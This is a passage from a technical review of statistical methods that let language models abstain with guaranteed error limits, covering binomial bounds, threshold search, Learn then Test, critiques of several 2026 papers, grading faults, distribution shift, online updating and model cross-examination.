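A stricter rule has the same problem. This model could have produced, by luck, any calibration results that lead the rule to allow answers, and 10% of those answers would be wrong. So no rule that ever allows answers can keep this error rate, averaged over calibration sets, within the limit for every possible model and score. A developer has to either accept a small chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative or assume something about the model.

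### Fifty-nine right answers

Most methods aim for a guarantee that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the system either declines every question or has a true error rate of at most 5% among the questions it answers.

This is simple for a threshold fixed beforehand. If the questions are independent, the calibration questions that clear the threshold are a random sample of those the system would answer, so the number of wrong answers among them follows a binomial distribution. Suppose 59 questions clear the threshold and the model gets them all right. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

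$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.85\%,$$

and it would be smaller still for any higher error rate. A developer who requires 59 right answers and no wrong ones will therefore approve an unsafe threshold less than 5% of the time. With 58 the chance is 5.1%, just too high. If one of the answers is wrong, the developer needs 93, and with two wrong, 124.

The 95% guarantee limits how often the procedure passes an unsafe system. It isn't the probability that a system that passed is safe. If a developer tests only unsafe systems, few will pass, but every one that does will be unsafe.

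The 59 counts only accepted answers, so the calibration set has to be larger. At an answer rate of 40%, getting 59 answers takes about 148 questions, and at 20% it takes about 295. For the overall error rate, 59 questions in total are enough.

### Searching for the threshold

A developer seldom knows a good threshold in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed finding one by binary search and tested the method on image classifiers, using the network's highest class probability as the score. The algorithm sorts the calibration images by score and computes a binomial upper bound on the error rate at the middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold, where the system answers more. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. With about 5,000 images this takes 13 tests, and each receives one thirteenth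 of the permitted chance of failure.

The experiments allowed a total chance of only 0.1% that the guarantee would fail. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a model with a target error rate of 1% answered 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% of the images, and 4.86% of those answers were wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the procedure to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

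Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that the error rate among answers can go up and down as the threshold changes, so a binary search may not find a threshold that meets the target. They are right, but the problem is limited because the algorithm also reports the bound for the threshold it returns. A developer can see when the bound misses the target and have the system abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge in a footnote that the bound can be far from the target if the score ranks answers badly.

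I​n my reading of the proof there is a separate gap.

It treats every threshold the search tests as fixed in advance, although the search chooses each one using earlier results from the same images. Dividing the chance of failure among all the thresholds the search could reach, instead of just the 13 it visits, would fix this.

### Correcting for several attempts

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a list of candidate thresholds. For each threshold, it uses the calibration set to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The system may use only thresholds for which the test rejects that hypothesis. Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck, so the tests need a correction.

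The simplest correction divides the permitted failure chance by the number of candidate thresholds. It requires surprisingly few additional accepted answers. With no wrong answers and a 5% limit, testing one threshold requires 59 accepted answers, testing ten requires 104 and testing a hundred requires 149.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids even this drawback. The developer lists the thresholds in advance from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The developer can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the error rate goes up and down along the list. But the list has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 59 answers, because a threshold that accepts fewer cannot pass.

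*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* compares Learn then Test with an uncorrected rule on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers given, the uncorrected rule's accuracy was slightly below the target. Learn then Test, set to 90% confidence, was much more cautious, and its results varied more between calibration sets.

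### The July 2026 abstention method

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply these ideas to language models. Their theorem requires a list of $K$ thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results. For each threshold, the developer computes an upper bound on the error rate among answers that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. All $K$ bounds then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The system uses the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the limit, or declines everything if there is none. (The theorem assumes only exchangeability, but the binomial step in its proof needs independent questions.)

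The algorithm Dong and Shinnou present is less strict than the theorem. It tries every calibration score as a threshold, runs each test at the full $\delta$, and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They call this fixed-sequence testing and justify it on the grounds that the error rate is nearly monotonic, but fixed-sequence testing would stop at the first failure. Suppose the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold and $\delta$ is 5%. Once the algorithm has tried thresholds that accept up to 124 answers, the chance that at least one has passed is about 9%, and it keeps growing as the algorithm tries more.

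The experiments used seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The score was semantic entropy over 10 sampled answers. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which calls for free-text answers. On TriviaQA an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6. Dong and Shinnou split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. These are some of the results for a 5% limit with the exact binomial bound:

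| Dataset and model | Error rate without abstention | Error rate among answers | Answer rate | Splits with no passing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
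| TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

*Error rates among answers and answer rates are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.*

The choice of bound matters a great deal at this limit. With Hoeffding's looser bound, six of the seven models had no passing threshold on TriviaQA in any of the 100 splits.

The two Vicuna results exceed the limit but don't refute the theorem, which allows some failures and counts a system that declines every question as a success. They do show that when thresholds rarely pass, the few splits that produce a passing threshold tend to be those in which the calibration half happened to look better than the test half. A developer with only one calibration set and a threshold that barely passes can't tell whether this has happened.

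*COIN*, an earlier method by Wang, Duan and colleagues, also omits the correction for testing several thresholds. Its written rule accepts a threshold only if every stricter one passes too. A system that followed this rule literally would never answer, because the strictest thresholds let through only one or two answers, and with so few the upper bound on the error rate is above 75%. The experiments must have used a looser rule.

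In one test by Wang, Duan and colleagues, using Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 25% limit on the error rate, Hoeffding's bound kept 92% of the right answers, 13 points more than the exact bound. Yet the exact bound is never looser than Hoeffding's, so it should keep at least as many on the same data. The likely explanation is that they give a split a score of zero if its test error rate exceeds the limit, which penalises a bound that brings the system close to the limit.

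### Assuming a safe starting point

The other approach is to assume something about the model. Wang, Ye and colleagues assume that the developer already has a safe threshold, called the anchor, with a known margin. The margin is the answer rate multiplied by the gap between the limit and the error rate among answers. Under a 5% limit, an anchor with an answer rate of 40% and an error rate of 2% has a margin of $0.4 \times (0.05 - 0.02) = 0.012$. The method then looks for a threshold that allows more answers, but only among the next few calibration scores below the anchor's confidence level. The margin offsets any mistakes this adds, so the error rate among answers stays within the limit on average over calibration sets.

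The gain can be small. With 1,000 calibration questions and a margin of 0.012, the less restrictive of the two formulas lets the search go only 10 scores past the anchor, which would add about 1 percentage point to an answer rate of 40%. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the margin from separate data, which brings back a small chance of failure.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead measures how much the chosen threshold changes when one question is removed from the calibration set. If the resulting increase in expected loss is at most $\beta$, the error rate among answers is at most $\alpha + \beta/r$. The paper's corollary leaves out the division by $r$, which Wang, Ye and colleagues include. In the ImageNet experiment $\beta$ was about 0.006, so the correction would be 0.6 percentage points if the system answered everything and 1.5 points if it answered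 40% of questions. But this $\beta$ was estimated by resampling the calibration data, and the paper doesn't prove that the estimate is large enough.

### Testing the April 2026 derivation

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* instead lets the developer choose the answer rate and gives a formula for a guaranteed lower limit on the share of answers that are right. For example, suppose the model gets 66 of 99 calibration questions right. The developer wants an answer rate of 50%, and at the resulting threshold the system gives 50 answers, 49 of them right.

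1. *Fix the answer rate.* The threshold is the 50th score, counting from the most confident. By exchangeability, the system answers a new question with a probability of at least 50% and less than 51%. This step is sound.
2. *Find the chance that a right answer clears the threshold.* Of the 66 right answers, 49 do. The paper takes 49/67, or 73.1%, as a lower limit on this chance for a new question. That would be valid if the developer had chosen the number 49 in advance. Here it comes from the data, so 73.1% is an estimate, and some calibration sets will make it too high.
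3. *Find the model's accuracy.* The paper sets the probability of a right answer equal to $c/n$, the observed share, which is 66/99. Exchangeability implies only that this share equals the true accuracy on average. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least 66 of 99 questions right about one time in ten. The step needs its own margin of error, and the paper gives it none.
4. *Combine them with Bayes' rule.* Writing $q$ for the limit from step 2 and $a$ for the chosen answer rate,

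$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{q}{a + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n} = \frac{0.731}{0.51} \times 0.667 \approx 95.6\%.$$

Most of these terms cancel, leaving slightly less than 49/51, which is the number of right answers given divided by one more than the number of answers given. The formula therefore gives slightly less than the accuracy observed on the calibration set, much as trial and error would. An exact binomial bound for one mistake in 50 answers gives a lower limit on accuracy of about 91%, with 95% confidence.

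That bound is also the natural repair. The threshold in step 1 depends only on the scores, and the developer chose it without looking at which answers were right. A binomial bound on the accepted answers therefore needs no correction for several attempts, and steps 2 to 4 become unnecessary. (Strictly, the count should leave out the answer whose score sets the threshold.)

The flaw in the derivation doesn't affect the paper's confidence score, which is a separate contribution. The score measures how much the model's internal layers, especially those thought to store facts, change the representation of the text as the model answers. A small trained classifier turns these measurements into a confidence score. On six datasets with the model Gemma-3-4B, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities. Training the score takes a lot of labelled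 data. Building it used 80% of each dataset, leaving 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

On average, 75.0% of the answers given were right, the highest share among the methods compared. This is a measured average, not a guaranteed minimum. The grading may be generous, because two larger models re-examined only the answers that a first check had marked wrong. This second check could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

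### What an average over questions leaves out

Like the overall limit, a limit on the error rate among answers applies only to an average. It doesn't limit the chance of error on a particular question, and the error rate in some subgroup can be much higher. If 5% of all answers are wrong and a tenth of the answers concern drug doses, up to half of the answers about drug doses could be wrong.

A guarantee for each question would be more useful, but calibration data can't provide one without further assumptions. If a topic accounts for one question in 100,000, a calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none about it. The model could then get every question on that topic wrong without affecting the calibration results. To guarantee a low error rate on every such topic, the system would have to decline nearly every question.

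Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) proved a result of this kind for prediction sets in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. When inputs practically never repeat, a method for predicting a number that guarantees coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, must give infinitely long intervals on average. They also studied a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage in every subgroup above a certain size without a list of the subgroups. To guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, the intervals must be about as long as those with 99% coverage overall. Intervals with 99% overall coverage already meet that guarantee, because even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, the misses would make up at most 10% of it. No method can do much better unless the developer adds assumptions or names the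 groups.

If the developer names the groups and the system can tell which group a question belongs to, separate calibration can give each group its own limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) covers group-wise limits for models that can abstain. Limiting the error rate among answers in each group takes even more data than limiting the overall error rate. With 50 subjects and a 5% limit, each subject needs at least 59 accepted answers, or 2,950 in all. At an answer rate of 40%, that takes about 7,400 calibration questions, which is enough only if the model makes no mistakes among the accepted answers. For all 50 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each subject needs 135 accepted answers.

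Groups can also overlap, as when a question is about both medicine and law. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* handles overlapping groups in a related problem, removing bias from predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. With 1,000 cases, a regression on group membership made the average prediction nearly unbiased for three racial groups and both sexes at once. The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups. It also concerns the bias of a numerical prediction, so it doesn't directly limit wrong answers from a system that abstains.

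An error limit for a named group still applies only to the average within that group. A system with a 5% error rate on its answers about medicine may do much worse on questions about children's doses, unless the developer listed those as a separate group.

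## Experiments that test the guarantee on a single model

When calibration and test questions come from the same source, the theory already implies that the average error rate will stay within the limit, so experiments mostly measure how many questions a system has to decline, given a real score and a practical number of calibration questions. If the questions or the model change after calibration, the theory no longer gives a limit, and only experiments can show how high the error rate goes.

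### Gemini Pro on long and short answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran their 2024 experiment on Google's Gemini Pro, a model long since superseded. They used 4,000 Temporal Sequences puzzles, many of which drew long answers, and 1,000 TriviaQA questions with short answers. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. They compared the log-probability of the model's first answer, a form of token probability, with the match count and the expected match count, each based on ten extra answers.

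| Calibration questions | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% (7.6%) | 10% (9.8%) | 21% (9.2%) |
| 15 | 58% (2.3%) | 50% (4.0%) | 60% (4.1%) |
| 20 | 14% (7.4%) | 12% (8.8%) | 42% (6.5%) |
| 100 | 12% (6.8%) | 15% (7.5%) | 33% (7.0%) |
| 3,200 | 11% (6.5%) | 12% (8.2%) | 22% (8.4%) |

*Share of Temporal Sequences questions declined with a 10% limit on the overall error rate. The overall error rate itself is in parentheses.*

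Every error rate in the table is within the limit, so calibration worked even for the worst score. However, a poor score makes the model decline more questions. With 3,200 calibration questions, the model declined about twice as many questions using log-probability as it did using either kind of match count, probably because the probability of a long answer depends so much on its wording. On TriviaQA the three scores performed about equally well.

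The jump at 15 calibration questions comes mainly from rounding. With 10 or 15 questions the rule allows no wrong answers at all, so the threshold has to exclude the model's most confident mistake, and a set of 15 is more likely to contain a very confident one. With 20 questions the rule allows one wrong answer, and most of the lost answers come back. (Each figure averages only ten random calibration sets, so some of the unevenness is chance.)

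The same tables contain results for high-probability guarantees, and some of these can't be right. With 10 calibration questions and a 10% error limit, no threshold can pass the test at 95% confidence, because even the exact binomial bound requires at least 29 answers, all of them correct. The system should therefore decline every question and make no errors, but the tables report an overall error rate of 12.3% for one of the bounds.

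### Votes among chains of reasoning

*Pause and Reflect*, from May 2026, applies the same rule to problems that a model solves step by step. The model writes 16 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. Each chain's vote is weighted by another score, usually from a reward model (a model trained to grade responses), whereas self-consistency counts all votes equally. The confidence score is the winning answer's share of the total weight. If three chains with weight 1 give one answer and two chains with weight 2 give another, the second answer wins with a confidence of 4/7.

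The experiments used 200 calibration questions and averaged results over 20 random splits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With a 5% limit on the overall error rate, the system answered 65% of the problems using plain votes and 80% using weighted votes. Some of this gain comes from having fewer ties. With only 4 chains, the plain vote share had 4 distinct values on this dataset and the system answered 34% of the problems, while the weighted share had 881 values and the system answered 62%. Weighting did not help Qwen3-14B, which answered 87% of the same problems with plain votes and 86% with weighted votes.

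The paper also gives a formula for what a poor score costs. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy when it answers everything, $R$ the overall error rate, and $\Delta$ the share of right answers that clear the threshold minus the share of wrong answers that clear it. The answer rate is then

$$r = \frac{R}{1-p} + p\,\Delta .$$

If the score is useless, $\Delta = 0$ and only the first term remains. At the same overall error rate, each percentage point of $\Delta$ adds $p$ percentage points to the answer rate.

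The small correction in the conformal rule reduced the number of comparisons in which the average error rate exceeded the limit from 18 of 28 to 4. In those 4, the excess was never more than 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Individual calibration sets were less reliable than the average, as the theory predicts. For Qwen3-14B on GSM8K with a 5% limit, the average error rate was 4.8%, but the error rate exceeded 5% in 45% of the splits.

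### Confident mistakes

Models can give wrong answers with as much confidence as right ones. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, split equally among trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. With Qwen3-4B, many trivia answers had zero entropy, meaning that all ten samples agreed. Some of these answers were right and others were wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

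The hidden-state probe that the researchers trained can, to some extent, distinguish between answers that all have zero entropy, since it gives them different scores. On Qwen's trivia answers, the AUROC was 0.84 for entropy, 0.89 for the probe and 0.91 for the two combined. For Llama-3.2-3B, however, entropy alone (0.88) did better than the probe (0.81) and the combination (0.86), so the best choice of score depends on the model.

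Their other test is closer to what a developer needs. For target error rates of 5% to 30% among answered questions, they chose the most lenient threshold that met the target on 150 calibration questions, then measured how far the error rate on 150 test questions was from the target. For Gemma-3-4B on trivia, the average gap was 21.5 percentage points with entropy and 5.7 with the combined score. For Qwen on biomedical questions, the combined score did worse, with a gap of 38.9 points compared with 19.7 for entropy.

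This test may make entropy look worse than it is, for two reasons. Phillips and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error, and a strict target leaves few accepted answers among 150 questions, so an uncorrected threshold would often miss the target even with a good score. They also assigned the model's ordinary error rate to a system that declined every question, whereas a conformal guarantee counts total abstention as a success. A large miss can therefore mean either that the system gave too many wrong answers or that it answered no questions. The finding about zero entropy doesn't depend on the thresholds or on how total abstention is scored.

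### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models will decline to answer a medical exam question if "abstain" is one of the choices. They took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two sources and had GPT-4.1-mini identify the fact most needed to answer each one correctly, then rewrite the question without it. Open and closed models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, answered the original and rewritten questions with and without the "abstain" choice.

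Models seldom chose to abstain when they should have. People reviewed 49 of the rewritten questions and thought that for 38 of them a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests. In this check, which used only the Qwen family, the model abstained on 5 of those 38 questions and on 2 of the other 11. Larger models weren't consistently better, example questions in the prompt made little difference, and turning on Qwen's reasoning mode made abstention slightly rarer.

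The researchers also computed conformal prediction sets with 90% coverage and used set size to measure uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing a key fact did, though part of that increase may have occurred simply because the sets could include the new option. Sets also tended to be larger where models abstained more. This suggests that set size could serve as a confidence score, but the researchers didn't use it to set an abstention threshold. Even if they had, the coverage guarantee wouldn't have applied to the decision to abstain, because the reference answer for a rewritten question is still the original exam answer. A set can therefore contain the "right" answer to a question that nobody should answer without more information.

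*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) does calibrate abstention for medical questions, using the way a consensus forms over several rounds of discussion as its signal.

### When the grading is wrong

Calibration also depends on the reference answers and the program that compares them with the model's. Grading errors can cause problems at strict limits. *Pause and Reflect* reports that on 35 of 1,300 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, all 16 of Qwen3-14B's chains agreed on an answer that the grader rejected. At least 24 of these answers were correct. The grader required an exact match, so it rejected −1/4 when the reference was −0.25.

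A calibration set of 200 contains about five such problems, all with the highest possible confidence. A 2% limit allows only three wrong answers, so in 90% of the splits the system had to decline every problem. At a 3% limit, this happened in half of the splits.

The same experiments had a second, larger grading fault. Qwen3 models end their reasoning with a closing tag, and the program that extracted answers sometimes left the tag attached, so correct answers were marked wrong. Removing the tag raised the plain-vote accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K from 73% to 91%, which means about two thirds of the model's apparent errors were correct answers. The paper's main results keep the original grading, so they understate how many questions this model could safely have answered.

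Both faults have the same effect as a match function that is too strict: the model answers fewer questions, but the error limit still holds. A wrong reference answer is more dangerous, because the model may give the same wrong answer and calibration then counts it as right. This probably happens most often when the model learned from the same sources as the people who wrote the references, but none of these experiments measured how often.

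### When the new questions are harder

*Pause and Reflect* also calibrated each system on one maths dataset and tested it on another. The two datasets were GSM8K and MATH, which is harder.

| Model | Calibrated on | Tested on | Error rate | Answer rate | Error rate after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K | MATH | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% |
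| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | MATH | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH | GSM8K | 0.1% | 9% | 6.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | GSM8K | 2.1% | 65% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | GSM8K | 14.0% | 82% | 8.5% |

*Overall error rates with a 10% limit. The last column uses a new threshold set on 25 labelled questions from the test dataset.*

The worst result came from Gemma, which got only about 9% of the GSM8K problems wrong. That was already within the limit, so calibration produced a threshold that almost every answer passed. On MATH, the system answered 99% of the problems and got 41% of all problems wrong. An accurate model calibrated on easy questions has almost no protection against hard ones. Tightening the limit to 5% still left the same system with a 34% error rate on MATH.

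The overall error rate is the share of questions the model would get wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that clear the threshold. In the two worst cases at the 10% limit, nearly all of the increase came from the first factor. The share of questions Gemma would get wrong was about 4.6 times as large on MATH as on GSM8K, while the share of those wrong answers that cleared the threshold barely changed. Applying a threshold set on hard questions to easy ones is safe but makes the model abstain more than necessary. Gemma answered 9% of problems when it could have answered nearly all of them.

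Grading errors may account for most of the excess in Qwen3-1.7B's 14.0%, which looks like an exception because GSM8K should be the easier test. The program marked this model's right answers wrong more often than any other model's, particularly on GSM8K.

Other experiments show an effect in the same direction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports an error rate of 23.3% against a 10% limit when a threshold set on easy questions was applied to questions that were hard for a separate reference model. With a threshold set on hard questions, the system declined every easy one, though a threshold set on easy questions would have let it answer them all with an error rate of 0.8%. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) covers the related task of keeping only the steps in a chain of reasoning that come before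 the first error. When the method was trained and calibrated on arithmetic, 14.8% of the openings it kept from GSM8K contained an error, against a limit of 5%.

### When the model's settings change

The model can change while the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision, two settings that operators often adjust after calibration. Temperature controls how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely option, and operators reduce numerical precision to save memory.

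The target coverage was 90%, meaning that the prediction sets should contain the right answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. All of these figures are for models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The drop was smaller on CommonsenseQA, from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on one of the other two datasets it was only a few points.

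Temperature alone can have this effect. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1, and calibration has set a cutoff of 0.15, so the prediction set contains three options. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. With the same cutoff, the set now contains two options, although the model itself has not changed.

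Abstention thresholds should have the same problem. A lower temperature raises the probability of the model's most likely option and makes repeated samples agree more often, so more wrong answers would pass a threshold set at a higher temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test abstention, and replacing a model with a newer version would be a bigger change than any they made. Since a change of temperature can reduce set coverage by 26 points, it would be unwise to assume that a threshold will still work after an update.

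### Repairs and what they assume

The most dependable repair is *recalibration*, which means collecting labelled questions from the new source and setting a new threshold. It assumes only that later questions resemble the new sample. In the table of maths results, recalibrating with 25 labelled problems brought every error rate below 10%, and for DeepSeek's model on MATH the rate fell from 26.1% to 8.4%. The answer rate also fell, from 86% to 41%, because the model is much worse at these problems. With 100 labels, the answer rate rose to 55% and the error rate was 11.3%, close enough to the limit that chance could explain the difference. But someone has to notice the change first, and the system makes too many mistakes until then.

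*Reweighting* reuses the old calibration questions. Suppose half of them are about history and half about medicine, but 80% of new questions are about medicine. Each medical question then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each history question a weight of 0.4. If the system wrongly answers 2% of history questions and 8% of medical ones at some threshold, the unweighted error rate is 5% and the weighted one is 6.8%, which is what users would experience. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas worked out the theory for prediction sets in 2019. For abstention, the rule becomes

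$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\lambda) + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha ,$$

where $\ell_i(\lambda)$ is the same loss as before on calibration question $i$, $w_i$ is that question's weight and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new question.

Reweighting works only if the mix of questions has changed and nothing else has. It can't correct for a change in the model, because the same question then has a different chance of a wrong answer. The developer also needs to know the weights or estimate them well, and every kind of new question must already appear in the calibration set, since no weight can make up for missing questions. Uneven weights also reduce the information in the calibration set, so 1,000 questions in this example carry about as much as 735 unweighted ones.

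If the developer knows which conditions may occur but not which one applies, the system can use the strictest of their thresholds. Doula and Mühlhäuser did the equivalent for prediction sets: they calibrated for each of the 12 settings and kept the most inclusive cutoff. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The method does not protect against a condition that the developer left out.

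*Online updating* adjusts the threshold after every question. Gibbs and Candès introduced the idea for prediction sets in 2021. A simple version for abstention, with scores between 0 and 1, is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the system answered question $t$ wrongly and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. A wrong answer raises the threshold a little, and a right answer or an abstention lowers it by much less. Adding up the steps over $T$ questions gives

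$$\text{average error rate} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta T} .$$

The threshold rises only after a wrong answer, and the system answers only while the threshold is at most 1, so the threshold never exceeds $1 + \eta$. If it starts at 0 or above, the average error rate is at most $\alpha + (1+\eta)/(\eta T)$. With a step of $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 30{,}000$ questions, the average error rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most 0.34 percentage points.

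This argument makes no assumption about the questions. They could change every day, or an adversary could choose them. But the limit covers only the average over the whole run. After a long series of easy questions the threshold may be very low, and when hard questions arrive the system will get many wrong before it recovers.

The method also requires someone to check every answer the system gives. Abstentions need no checking because $e_t$ is always 0 for them. If users don't notice or report a wrong answer, the rule treats it as right and lowers the threshold, so the guarantee covers only the errors that people catch. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies limited feedback of this kind. It tests models including GPT-5.4 on questions that switch, once or repeatedly, between two datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

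### Learned scores and thresholds without labels

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence score for small models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support ticket. The score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from features such as the highest option probability and the gap between the top two. They fitted it on one half of the calibration data and used the other half for fixed-sequence testing, to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10% with 90% confidence. Because of this split, the guarantee holds for new questions from the same source.

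Saeed and colleagues then changed the conditions, using new subjects, different proportions of correct labels, requests that fit none of the options, and reworded or reordered lists. With the learned score, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. With the highest option probability and a threshold set by the same procedure, it did so in 5 to 15. With a rule that answers only when a conformal prediction set contains a single option, it did so in 9 to 14, though the guarantee for such sets covers how often they include the correct option, not the error rate among answers. At 90% confidence and with no change in conditions, the expected number of failures is at most about 3 in 27, so the learned score came close to its nominal reliability. One likely reason is that its training and calibration data included two other datasets that stood in for shifted conditions. As they acknowledge,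 no guarantee covers shifts that the calibration data don't represent.

Suppose a developer sets thresholds without labels for two models that produce identical answers and scores. The first model's confident answers are right for its subject, and the second model's are wrong for its subject. Unlabelled data look the same in both cases, so any rule that doesn't use labels picks the same threshold for both models. That threshold will be unsafe for one of them unless it makes both abstain on nearly every question. To guarantee a limit on the error rate, the developer has to assume something that only labels can check, such as that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

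*Pause and Reflect* tried a fixed cutoff, answering whenever the winning answer had more than half of the weighted vote. The overall error rate ranged from 4.3% to 9.6% across models and datasets. With a 5% limit, this cutoff failed on all 20 splits in every case except Qwen3-14B on GSM8K with the grading fault corrected.

Unlabelled data are more useful for detecting change. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each label in a window of 50 decisions with how often it had done so before. This detected 95–99% of changes in how often each label was the correct one. Monitors based on confidence or on the input text had missed these changes. A developer who detects a change can collect new labels or switch to a stricter threshold, but detection alone doesn't show which threshold is now safe.

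Such an alarm would miss some changes. If a country elects a new president, a model may keep naming the old one with the same confidence. The questions, the scores and the mix of answers stay the same, and only the correct answer changes. Reweighting fails for the same reason, so the developer needs new labels. None of these experiments compared calibration questions with questions from a later date or measured error rates in a deployed system. They used benchmark datasets, where the researchers knew when the conditions had changed and already had the correct answers.

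## Experiments in which models check each other's answers

A second model may correctly answer a question that the first gets wrong in every sample. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) argues for collaboration because models have different knowledge gaps and can therefore find each other's. The simplest way to try this is to have one model question, review or dispute another's answer in words.

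### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, based their method on courtroom cross-examination. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second, the examiner, asks questions about it, follows up for at most five rounds, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In their example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee replies "Hymenaeus", and the examiner rejects the claim.

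The experiments used GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all long out of date. In two of the three pairings, one model was both examiner and examinee, so the experiments mostly tested for contradictions within a single model's knowledge. In the third, ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B. In the strongest version of the method, each claim was examined three times and the majority decided. Across four sets of factual questions, 79–88% of the claims that the examiner rejected were wrong, and it caught 71–84% of all wrong claims. Asking the model whether it was sure never caught more than 38%.

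These figures are the precision and recall used to compute abstain F1, so they can be converted into error rates. ChatGPT got about 23% of TriviaQA questions wrong. If the system abstained whenever the examiner rejected a claim, it would answer about 78% of the questions and get 5% to 6% of those answers wrong.

The method fails when a model's false answers are consistent with each other. One examinee answered that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same number when the examiner checked. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found false replies of this kind in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim. The examiner's only evidence is the examinee's replies, so its own knowledge can help only through its questions and its final verdict.

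A later method, *Cross-Examiner* (2025), extracts simple facts from a model's explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. It tests whether the explanation is consistent, not whether the answer is right.

### Cooperate and Compete on one question

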